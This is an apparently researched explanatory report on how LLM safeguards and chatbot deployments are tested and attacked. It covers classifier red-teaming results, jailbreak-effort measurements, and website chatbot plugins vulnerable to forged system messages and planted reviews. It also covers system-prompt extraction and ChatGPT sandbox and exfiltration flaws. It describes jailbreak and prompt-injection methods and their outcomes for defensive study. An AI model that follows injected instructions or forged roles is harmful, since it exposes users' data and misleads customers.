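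In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people passed at least the first question, and together they spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four people did so in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had completed it.

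Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness.

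### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. The first replaces the old output filter, which read only the answer and so could miss one whose meaning was clear only alongside the question. Its replacement, an exchange classifier, judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made the filter harder to evade but increased the computation it needed by half.

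The second change reduced that computing load by screening in two steps, as in the earlier example with Llama Guard and o3. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a large one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first step accounts for more than three quarters of this.

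The third change replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model writes each token, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate small classifier. With the first step nearly free and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the average cost falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of 0.43.

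The probe has to score every token, but each training label applies to a whole conversation. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm on that paragraph. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Positions that look harmless then hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

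For exchanges that reach the second step, the final score combines the probe (55%) and the large classifier (45%). On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination did better than either part alone, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes. This static test couldn't show how attackers would adapt to the defence, so the researchers also had people attack the finished system.

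### What the 1,700 hours showed

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the finished system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried to get it to answer eight CBRN questions and could earn up to $35,000. Language models graded each answer by listing the key details in an unguarded model's reply and checking how many of them the answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's reply. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all eight questions, and a "high-risk vulnerability" on at least six.

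No participant found a universal jailbreak, and one found a high-risk vulnerability. The next table compares this system with the earlier versions. It shows compute use relative to Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the first design, which has separate input and output filters.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
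| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline claim is that the final system uses 40 times less computation than the compute-intensive exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the first design. Part of the reduction came from newer models and more efficient software.

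The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the new system scored real traffic alongside the existing one. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the first design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is much smaller. The 0.05% isn't a false positive rate, because it doesn't separate refusals of harmless messages from refusals of real attacks.

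The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but limited. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person are not. The researchers also changed the rewards and four of the eight questions between the tests.

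A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk vulnerability passed on at least six of eight, so it might well qualify under that definition. According to another footnote, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

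Anthropic designed the filters, ran the programme and set the criterion. The tests covered only CBRN subjects, so they provide no evidence about fraud, harassment or the camping shop's free shipping.

### Tests by a public institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard of its reward programme. UK AISI didn't specify which generation of Constitutional Classifiers it had attacked.

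The conditions explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. The attack took months of research, while Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with less time and fewer queries. UK AISI also used accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that an ordinary account would probably have been closed after so many flagged messages. It therefore advises providers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Even an exchange classifier evaluates one conversation at a time, so it can't detect that an account has come close to the limit thousands of times. Both companies received the findings before publication and have added countermeasures.

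UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gives the times in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* as about ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. He calls time a rough measure. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes do not include finding a new one.

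The effort also depends on the subject. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In a competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies credits most of the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers. His team had still broken every model it tested.

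### Why the results don't contradict each other

A company can truthfully report that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, even if someone posts a harmful answer from its chatbot online during the same period. The company tested eight questions on its most heavily guarded subject, whereas a single harmful answer on any subject is enough for such a post.

The same attack can produce different results depending on how success is counted. If a jailbreak has a 70% chance of passing on each of eight questions, independently, its attack success rate is 70%. It has about a 55% chance of passing on at least six questions, which Anthropic would call a high-risk vulnerability, but only about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of passing on all eight. Actual figures would differ because real questions vary in difficulty and attackers retry the ones that failed. Still, the rate above 90% from Nasr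 and colleagues and the count of zero from Anthropic measure different things.

The defences also differ. Most of those Nasr and colleagues broke were single research methods for general use, and several changed only the prompt. Anthropic combined a probe, a trained classifier and a model with its own safety training, and focused them on a few subjects.

For the camping shop, the tests of injection defences are more relevant than the CBRN results, because its main worry is a planted review. The attacker in those tests had more help than an outsider normally would. Someone who posts a review can ask the shop's chatbot about the bottle and read the answer, but sees no filter scores and may wait days for the review to enter the store. The shop can slow adaptation further by limiting how often one account may post or edit reviews.

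## Measurements of chatbots on public websites

In November 2025, Kaya and colleagues published a study of 17 chatbot plugins and the websites that use them. They wanted to find out how often an outsider's text can enter a real chatbot's document store, which the laboratory attacks through retrieved documents depend on, and how often the application labels every message correctly, which the instruction hierarchy depends on.

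A plugin is an add-on that puts a chatbot on a website and connects it to a commercial model. The researchers chose plugins that serve small businesses and left out more expensive services such as Zendesk, which they consider less prone to these weaknesses. Seven of the 17 plugins work only with WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. These seven contact the model provider from the site's own server, and the site owner pays the provider directly. The other ten work on any site, and the companies that make them run the chatbot on their own servers and charge a regular fee.

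### From a web archive to working chatbots

Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a page's code. Kaya and colleagues searched for these traces in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The August 2024 snapshot covered 38.3 million registered domains, and 10,417 of them (0.027%) contained a trace. By April 2025, the number had risen to 17,474.

A trace doesn't prove that a site has a working chatbot, so in September 2024 the researchers visited 200 sites from the list.

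| Check | Sites that passed |
|---|---|
| The site was online | 195 |
| The page still contained the plugin's trace | 180 |
| A chatbot was visible | 162 |
| The chatbot answered | 125 |

The chatbot therefore worked on 62.5% of the sites. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 69%, or 5,800 to 7,200 of the 10,417 sites. WordPress sites made up a larger share of the sample than of the full list, and chatbots worked on only 39 of these 84 sites, compared with 86 of the 116 others. Weighting the two groups by their share of the full list raises the estimate to 65%. On 13 sites, the chatbot failed because the owner's OpenAI account had run out of quota, and on two because the chosen model was no longer available. Kaya and colleagues suggest that many developers may lack the expertise or resources to keep a chatbot running reliably.

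The paper's figure of more than 10,000 websites is therefore a count of installations, roughly a third of which probably had no working chatbot. The same applies to its count of sites affected by each weakness.

### A conversation history that nobody checks

The researchers installed every plugin on their own test site, filled it with product pages copied from popular online shops, and watched the traffic between the browser and the plugin.

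A chatbot needs the earlier messages to interpret a new one, so the application has to keep a record of the conversation. Some plugins keep it on a server. Eight of the 17, with about 8,000 installations, instead had the visitor's browser send the record back with each new message, and none checked whether anyone had changed it. A visitor could therefore add fake chatbot replies to the record in all eight plugins. Seven also accepted fake system messages, which carry the same label as the developer's instructions.

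In the camping shop example, a customer's demand for free computer code is normally labeled as a user message, so the shop's system prompt outranks it. If the customer can forge a system message, the demand has the same label as the shop's rules, and the model can't use rank to reject it. Training on the instruction hierarchy helps little here because, as Kaya and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover false labels.

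Owners were unlikely to notice forged messages because none of the eight plugins displayed them in its logs. The logs showed the chatbot's original greeting even if an attacker had replaced it, and they left out all system messages, real or forged. For three of the plugins, owners could find the complete requests in the model provider's logs, but they would have no reason to look there unless they already suspected a problem.

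### Reviews stored together with the shop's own text

Fifteen plugins could fill the chatbot's document store by reading the site's pages automatically. Kaya and colleagues tried them on test pages, and the plugins consistently collected text written by visitors, such as reviews, along with the site's own descriptions. Many plugins reread the site at regular intervals, so a new review can enter the store without the owner doing anything. At least one can also copy the page a visitor is viewing directly into the model's input.

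Correct labels would limit the damage, but only one of the fifteen plugins gave the retrieved text the low-ranking tool label. Seven inserted it as a system message, four as an earlier reply from the chatbot and three as a message from the user. The classifications are less certain for most of the commercially hosted plugins, because the researchers couldn't see the requests to the model. Instead, they asked the chatbot which label the text had carried and took the majority answer over five products.

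A planted review stays in the chatbot's data store and can affect every later customer, whereas a forged history affects only one conversation. Thirteen of the fifteen plugins did not show the retrieved text in their logs. If the camping shop's chatbot started to recommend a rival, such a log would show the owner a question about tea and a strange answer, but not the review that caused it.

### Thirteen shops out of 100

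To measure exposure, Kaya and colleagues asked shops' chatbots about reviews that were already on the sites. They considered it unethical to use the more obvious test, which is to post a review containing an instruction and see whether the chatbot follows it.

The researchers randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most widely used plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. They asked each of the 36 shops' chatbots up to five questions, such as why a particular customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen chatbots gave specific details from the reviews, which means the plugin had passed visitors' text to the model.

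A different random sample of 100 shops would have produced a somewhat different number. The Wilson formula, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.13), n is the sample size (100) and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The result is (0.1492 ± 0.0687) ÷ 1.0384, or 7.8% to 21.0%.

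This interval accounts only for sampling error among shops that use this one plugin. The sample is too narrow to support the claim in the paper's abstract that about 13% of e-commerce websites have exposed their chatbots in this way, since it doesn't represent online shops in general, many of which have no chatbot. The percentage may also be based on quite a small number of shops. If shops made up a tenth of this plugin's roughly 4,000 sites, as they did of the whole list, and about three quarters of them had working chatbots, 13% would be about 40 shops.

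For an owner who already uses this plugin and displays reviews, the more relevant figure is 36% (13 of 36), with a wide confidence interval of about 22% to 52%.

The count probably misses some exposed shops, because several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers and visitors' text can enter through guest posts, support threads and other pages that the researchers did not ask about. However, an exposed shop is not necessarily easy to attack. The researchers' questions referred directly to a review, so the search program was likely to return it. The audit did not test whether a planted review would rank among the top results for an ordinary question and then change the model's answer, the two conditions that Zou and colleagues set out for a successful attack.

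There is little sign so far that visitors are exploiting this weakness on a large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections. Only 220 (1.8%) came from comments and similar contributions by visitors, on 81 hosts, while site operators had written about 81%. Operators often have defensive reasons, such as deterring programs that copy their pages. Google also describes site authors who add instructions so that AI summaries include useful context, which it considers benign. A search for known phrases can't find a planted review that reads like a customer's opinion, so the number of visitors' injections could be much higher.

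Plugins mostly strip out a page's code, which may make injections more likely to work. In the same study, across 13 models, injections took effect in 3.9% of trials when the model received a page as plain text and in 1.1% when it also received the page's code. The difference may be smaller for reviews that everyone can see, because many of the injections in the study were hidden from human readers and the code showed that they were hidden.

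### What the researchers allowed themselves on live sites

Asking about a review is close to what an ordinary customer might do, but another part of the study went further. Kaya and colleagues used the forged-history weakness on 300 live sites, all with the same plugin, to try to obtain the system prompts and learn how site owners configure their chatbots.

A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. In total, 219 chatbots (73%) revealed what seemed to be their system prompt. The researchers had no originals for comparison, so they counted a reply if at least three of its sentences read like instructions to a chatbot. A model can invent such text, but most of these prompts were almost certainly genuine, since about 76% of them contained more than four fifths of a published template and 31% were exact copies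 of one.

The researchers used only their own temporary chat sessions and avoided lasting changes to the site or the chatbot, apart from entries in the plugin's logs. Every request carried their contact details and came from an IP address that led to a page describing the research and how to opt out. They kept the collected data within the team. They chose a plugin whose developer ran a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to report security flaws, and reported their findings through it.

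The researchers did not attack any tools on live sites, because a tool call might send a message or change a record. The plugin leaked a list of active tools in its page code, so they could count the tools without talking to the chatbots. In April 2025, two months after the plugin introduced tools, 144 chatbots had at least one. Web search and appointment booking were the most common. On 42 chatbots, the site's own developers built tools, for example to track orders.

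These precautions made harm unlikely, but the 300 site owners had not consented to the tests. The bug bounty came from the plugin's developer. Owners could opt out only if they noticed the test, and the plugin's logs did not show the messages they would have needed to see. The contact details probably reached the plugin company's servers and not the shops.

### What broken role boundaries are worth to an attacker

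Kaya and colleagues used their replica of the water-bottle shop to measure the effect of wrong labels without involving real customers. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released by mid-2025, and ran each combination of settings ten times.

The researchers based three system prompts on the ones they had collected. The loose prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent but did not strictly forbid other tasks. The hardened prompt forbade anything unrelated to that role, and the third added an explicit ban on coding. The researchers then tried to make the chatbot write code and, in a separate test, misuse a notification tool to send a link of the attacker's choice to everyone in the company.

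According to the paper's summary, unauthorised tasks such as coding succeeded in 25–100% of cases when role boundaries were broken and in 0–25% when they were intact. Only OpenAI's models accept additional system messages during a conversation, so for a fairer comparison the next table uses the detailed results for the five OpenAI models. It compares ordinary user messages with forged system messages.

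| System prompt | Coding, user message | Coding, forged system message | Tool misuse, user message | Tool misuse, forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0% | 98% | 2% | 30% |
| Hardened | 0% | 62% | 0% | 40% |
| Hardened, with a ban on coding | 0% | 24% | 2% | 60% |

None of these models wrote any code when the attacker could send only user messages. Across all 11 models, user messages succeeded in 10% of trials with the loose prompt, almost entirely because of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in none with either hardened prompt. When the attacker could forge a system message, even the explicit ban failed in about a quarter of the trials. Forged chatbot replies were less effective than forged system messages, succeeding in 15% to 59% of trials across all 11 models, but they also worked on models from Anthropic and Google.

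Hardened system prompts did not protect the tool. The success rate of forged system messages even rose with stricter prompts, which Kaya and colleagues take as a sign that protecting the chatbot's role and protecting its tools are largely separate problems. The choice of model mattered far more. With nothing but user messages, the attack succeeded in every trial on the three Gemini models and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and in none on Claude Sonnet 4. (For two of these results, coding under the loose prompt and the lowest rate of tool misuse for any provider, the paper's text gives about 20%, while its table shows 10% and at most 2%.)

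The ten runs of each setting usually had the same outcome, so the percentages mostly reflect how many of the models one particular text worked on. The researchers had written five versions of each attack and kept the best, but did not revise it after failures. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often, and newer models might be more resistant.

For the indirect attack, the researchers added a review to a product page of the replica. The review told the chatbot to search for a rival brand and show the links. A customer then asked an innocent question about the product. When the application added the retrieved text to the system prompt, the attack succeeded in 28–41% of trials, depending on the system prompt and on whether tags marked the retrieved text as data. When the application correctly labeled the text as a tool result, the rate was 6–13%.

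Some of the more capable models were the most vulnerable to text added to the system prompt. With the loose prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instructions in the review in nine of ten runs and Claude 3.5 Haiku in none. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are also better at following instructions in a system prompt, whoever wrote them. Tags around the retrieved text made OpenAI's models considerably less vulnerable but did little for Google's. In one setting with OpenAI's models, the tags reduced the attack success rate from 38% to 8%.

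### Fixes and prototype defences

The forged-history weakness has a reliable fix that doesn't depend on the model. The plugin can keep the conversation on its server, or the server can attach a code to each message, computed from a secret the visitor doesn't have, so that any altered message fails the check.

Kaya and colleagues reported the weakness to the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the company behind the most widely used plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected installations, had moved the history to its server and adopted stricter prompt templates that explicitly forbid coding. Because the company runs the chatbot for its customers, the fix presumably reached all of them without their having to do anything.

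The second most widely used plugin remained vulnerable. Its developer said that some features depend on changing messages, and added only a warning in the logs. The other six were also still vulnerable when the paper appeared. By the paper's counts, these seven plugins had about 5,700 installations in April 2025.

The researchers told the developers of the two most widely used plugins about the risk from reviews, but neither acted. They also reported that one plugin displayed its system prompts to any visitor and that another exposed site owners' OpenAI access keys. The developers promptly fixed the first problem but only partly fixed the second.

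Since plugin developers are unlikely to adopt expensive defences, the researchers built two cheap prototypes. One, UGCBuster, looks for the parts of a page that hold visitors' text. It groups the page's content by its position in the code and uses a language model to identify which groups look like comments, usernames or ratings. The site owner can then keep those parts out of the document store. On three pages from each of ten real shops, UGCBuster found every part that held visitors' text and wrongly marked one other, at about $0.05 per page. With only ten shops tested, this result is compatible with it missing visitors' text on up to about 26% of shops.

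For the camping shop, UGCBuster would remove the planted review but also the honest one about the leaking lid. As a milder option, Kaya and colleagues mention keeping the reviews but clearly marking them as outside text. In their experiments, this made the attack less successful but did not prevent it.

The second prototype uses a language model to add rules to a tool's instructions, for example that the notification tool may use only its preset channel and topics. It reduced attack success rates by 40–75%. If this means a relative reduction, an attack that previously always worked would still succeed in 25–60% of attempts. The paper's conference reviewers noted that nobody had tested either defence against strong adaptive attacks. The second defence calls for particular caution because it changes only the wording the model receives, and Nasr and colleagues overcame two such defences more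 than 95% of the time.

An application can enforce some of these limits itself. If the notification tool always posts to the preset channel, whatever the model outputs, no wording can redirect the message, although an attacker may still influence its content.

### Other surveys of live chatbots

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 chatbots from each of six large platforms where developers build and publish them, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They tried to obtain the system prompts with queries that security communities had already published. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 chatbots leaked their prompts, and the rate on each platform was between 81% and 93.5%.

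Yang and colleagues used only the normal chat interface, where a plain request had worked on 1% of the plugin chatbots. The two results are compatible because they used known attack queries and submitted each one ten times. In case a chatbot had invented the prompt, they asked the developer to confirm the leak where they could. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of ten attempts and two researchers agreed.

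About 52% of the chatbots that leaked their prompts had instructions not to reveal them. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. The instructions clearly fail often, but one can't tell whether they help at all without also knowing how common they were among the 136 chatbots that did not leak.

The damage from a leaked prompt depends on what the developer put in it. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application works, which would help someone copy it. In 1.6% of cases, the prompt also contained access credentials, such as a popular travel planner's key to a map service. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

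The coding experiment in the water-bottle replica has a real counterpart. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a security report about a project that turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a free service for coding programs. They found 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to chatbots and similar products, 93% of them created in 2026. Most use general assistants such as DeepSeek and Gemini, so the count is weak evidence of how often people misuse shop chatbots. The projects do show demand for free model access, which gives people a motive to misuse even a chatbot that has no secrets and sells only camping equipment.

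In a small test in June 2026, Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* (2026) gave 12 consumer assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a link to a web page with a hidden instruction. One obeyed it and three warned the user. Each assistant received its own unlisted page on a site the testers ran, so other visitors were unlikely to come across the instruction, and the testers could see from the server log which assistants had fetched their pages. The hidden text was plainly recognizable as an instruction. The testers deliberately left out the harder case, in which an attacker works the instruction into natural prose.

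Other recent surveys of live chatbots study different risks. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) and *Tracking Conversations* (2026) measure how chat platforms expose users' conversations and identities. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines site owners who instruct their own chatbots to manipulate customers. Correct message roles don't protect customers in that case, because the harmful instruction comes from the developer and the model correctly ranks it above the customer's messages.

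## Case reports of flaws in commercial chatbots

A case report describes one flaw, or a few related ones, in a particular product, usually after the provider has fixed it, whereas a survey measures how many chatbots share a known weakness. Case reports also include parts of the pipeline that filter tests don't cover, such as the page that displays the answer and the programs that keep users' accounts separate.

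Three of the five cases compared here concern ChatGPT. In September 2026, Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, described a hidden channel between users' accounts. In November it described a way around Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outside connections. Between those two reports, the security firm Parameter Labs showed that opening a shared conversation could expose the reader's private ones. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the fourth case, a series of attacks on companies' support chatbots. The fifth is a 2025 demonstration of an attack on an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making chatbots without writing code.

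| Case | What the attacker needed | What failed | What the researchers demonstrated | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | A logged-in user who opened a link | Isolation of displayed content | Reading private conversations and acting through the account | Eight days after the report |
| Lockdown Mode | A user who chatted with the attacker's custom chatbot | Isolation of displayed content | Sending out chat messages and showing fake pages | 18 September 2026 |
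| Channel between accounts | A hostile prompt, shared conversation or custom chatbot | Separation of accounts, and the model's handling of hostile text | Retrieving data from a connected Gmail account | OpenAI shut down the internal service involved |
| Support chatbots | Mostly an email or a chat message | Mainly identity checks | Reading another customer's data | Varies by company |
| Copilot Studio agent | Emails to the agent | The model's handling of hostile text, and control of its tools | Extracting a customer database | The injection used no longer works |

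Reports of these cases mention no real victims. Parameter Labs looked for evidence of misuse and found none, but outside researchers normally can't search a provider's logs.

### A flaw that begins after the output filter

ChatGPT can show a working preview of web-page code in a conversation. Because such code could do anything, ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, which is supposed to isolate it from the rest of the page. Parameter Labs found that another component on the page accepted messages without properly checking where they came from. Code from the preview could use this flaw to escape the sandbox, and the browser then treated it as part of ChatGPT.

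According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), an attacker could list the victim's conversations, read ones the victim had never shared and send parts of them to an outside server. The attacker could also act through the victim's account. The first version of the attack required the victim to click on the preview, but in a later version, opening the link was enough. The researchers tested both versions only on accounts they controlled.

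This was an ordinary software failure. Even a model that always ignored hostile instructions would not have prevented it, because the victim only opens a conversation the attacker has already created. The victim sends the model nothing, so the input and output filters have no new prompt or answer to check. In the formula Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), the attack starts after the outer filter has finished.

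The filters could have checked the text when the attacker created the conversation, but they would have found web-page code, which need not contain threats, weapon instructions or anything else they look for. A judge would also have found no harmful answer. A test that stopped at the output filter would therefore have recorded a harmless exchange, although the same text could expose the private conversations of anyone who opened the link.

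To find such a flaw, a tester has to include the chatbot's display in the test. One way is to put a distinctive sentence in a private conversation on one test account, open a link shared from a second account, and check whether the sentence leaves the first account. The tester should repeat this on the website and in the desktop and phone apps, which may display the same content differently. Testing through the API can't reveal the flaw, because the API returns text and leaves the display to the developer.

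Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October 2026. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its severity rating three days later and blocked the attack on the web by 26 October. It paid the researchers $5,000, and they published their report on 28 October. The makers of the component did not change its default settings until 31 October, so other websites that used it with the old settings may have remained exposed for at least three days after publication.

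In 2025, ChatGPT's shared conversations had a display flaw. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG injection* reports that images containing code could show readers deceptive messages on a site they trusted. OpenAI reportedly disabled link sharing while a full fix was pending. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as CVE-2025-43714.

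### Lockdown Mode and the value of closed connections

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for businesses and schools and opened it to personal accounts in June. It accepts that some injections will succeed and tries to prevent the theft of data that might follow. The developer Simon Willison describes three conditions that together make such theft possible: the system has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content and it can communicate with the outside world. Lockdown Mode mainly restricts the third. The help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists these limits:

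- Web browsing uses only cached pages, which are copies saved earlier, so ChatGPT doesn't have to contact the site.
- ChatGPT doesn't fetch images from the web and may not show images in ordinary answers.
- Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the web, are off.
- Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor.
- ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, although it can still work on files that the user uploads.

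Suppose an employee of the camping shop uploads a customer list and a supplier's document with a hidden instruction to send the list to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction in 40 of 1,000 such sessions and can reach that address, the attacker gets 40 lists. A better-trained model might reduce this to ten. Closing every outgoing connection would reduce it to zero, even if the model still tried to send the list 40 times.

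The 40 employees might still get wrong answers. OpenAI acknowledges that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can affect ChatGPT's behaviour in Lockdown Mode, and it does not guarantee that data can't escape. The setting would also not stop a planted review that recommends a rival, because the attacker only wants the customer to read the answer, which requires no outgoing connection.

Willison (2026) considers ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode promising because fixed rules enforce its limits. Sufficiently devious text might get past a filter that is itself a language model, but it can't unblock a connection. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined data theft. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the mode as suitable for people at elevated risk, for whom the loss of functions is worthwhile.

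The protection also depends on an organisation's settings. In administrator-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app. OpenAI recommends against enabling any action in an untrusted app. Even in a trusted app, it advises against letting the model write anything a malicious person might see. If the model can post a customer list where an attacker can read it, the attacker needs no other connection to get the data. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

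Check Point found an outgoing path that Lockdown Mode did not restrict. A web page preview could open a new window outside its sandbox. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that the victim had to chat with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that the attacker had configured and shared. The attacker could then show a fake update or login page, or collect messages from the chat. The author of a custom GPT writes its system prompt, so the model may have ranked its instructions correctly when it displayed the hostile page.

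The headline of The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) is accurate only for ChatGPT Classic, an old desktop app that OpenAI plans to close in January 2027. An attacker could steal chats there without a click because the app's built-in browser opened new windows without waiting for the user. Installing malware still required the victim to click a download link.

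On 18 September 2026, OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible for the flaw. Check Point then repeated its test and confirmed that the method no longer worked. Neither Clubic nor The Hacker News gives the date Check Point reported the flaw, so readers can't tell from their accounts how long the fix took.

Exactly one month after this fix, Parameter Labs reported a flaw in the same preview feature. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two vulnerabilities were different. Removing the permissions had closed one way out of the sandbox but left another open. A successful retest of a repaired flaw is therefore weak evidence that the whole component is secure.

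### A message between two accounts

The September report concerns the containers in which ChatGPT runs code. Each conversation gets its own isolated container, and containers from different accounts can't contact each other directly. But according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, they could all reach one internal service, where one container could read data that another had left.

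In Check Point's demonstration, the attacker's session used this service to send a task to the victim's ChatGPT, which fetched information from a connected Gmail account and returned it the same way. The victim's conversation still looked normal. The attacker didn't need the victim's password, because the victim had already allowed ChatGPT to read the mail. InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the same method could reach Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub if the user had connected them.

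The attack depended on a failure in the model, which treated hostile text as a task to carry out, and a failure in the software, which let a shared service carry the task and the stolen data between accounts. Fixing either would have stopped this attack. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* that OpenAI confirmed it had decommissioned the service, and that the channel was already gone when Check Point finished its report. Decommissioning the service removed this path but did not change how the model responds to hostile text, so a similar attack could become possible if someone finds another path.

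Check Point Research's earlier *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) described one such path, a hidden connection from ChatGPT's code environment to the public internet. A single hostile prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak messages and uploaded files. In both cases, a tester who read only the displayed answers could have missed the theft. The tester would also have to record tool calls and network traffic, which usually requires the provider's help.

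### Support chatbots that serve the wrong person

Inti De Ceukelaire presented his work on support chatbots at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference, in 2026. Some of these chatbots can read bills, edit profiles or transfer money, so they must identify the customer correctly. In several of his attacks, the program that verified the sender and the chatbot that looked up the account matched the same message to different people. The chatbot could then reveal one customer's data to another.

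Content filters help little here, because a request to see a bill is harmless when it comes from the account's owner. Better refusal training wouldn't help much either, because the model often cannot check an identity that the surrounding software has already accepted. Protecting only one channel may also not be enough. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that companies sometimes checked callers to an automated telephone line less strictly than chat users.

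A developer can prevent much of this by checking identity outside the model. In the camping shop, the program that looks up orders could take the customer number from the login and ignore any number the model supplies. A customer who manipulated the model would then still see only their own orders. Workplace assistants have a similar problem. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports a month-long exercise against two assistants in use at a company. Both acted with the broad permissions of a service account when they should have used those of the employee who asked.

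Other attacks in De Ceukelaire's collection depended on text that the model treated as fact. In one, a support chatbot's document store held both official pages and community forum comments, and the chatbot repeated an invented discount code from a comment. Kaya and colleagues found that website plugins similarly mix reviews with shops' own text.

Some companies require an employee to approve what the chatbot proposes, which should limit the damage. De Ceukelaire showed that the employee and the model can receive different versions of the same message, so the employee may see an ordinary request and approve an action that the hidden version caused. Approval protects better if the employee sees exactly what the tool is about to do, such as the amount of a refund and the account it will go to.

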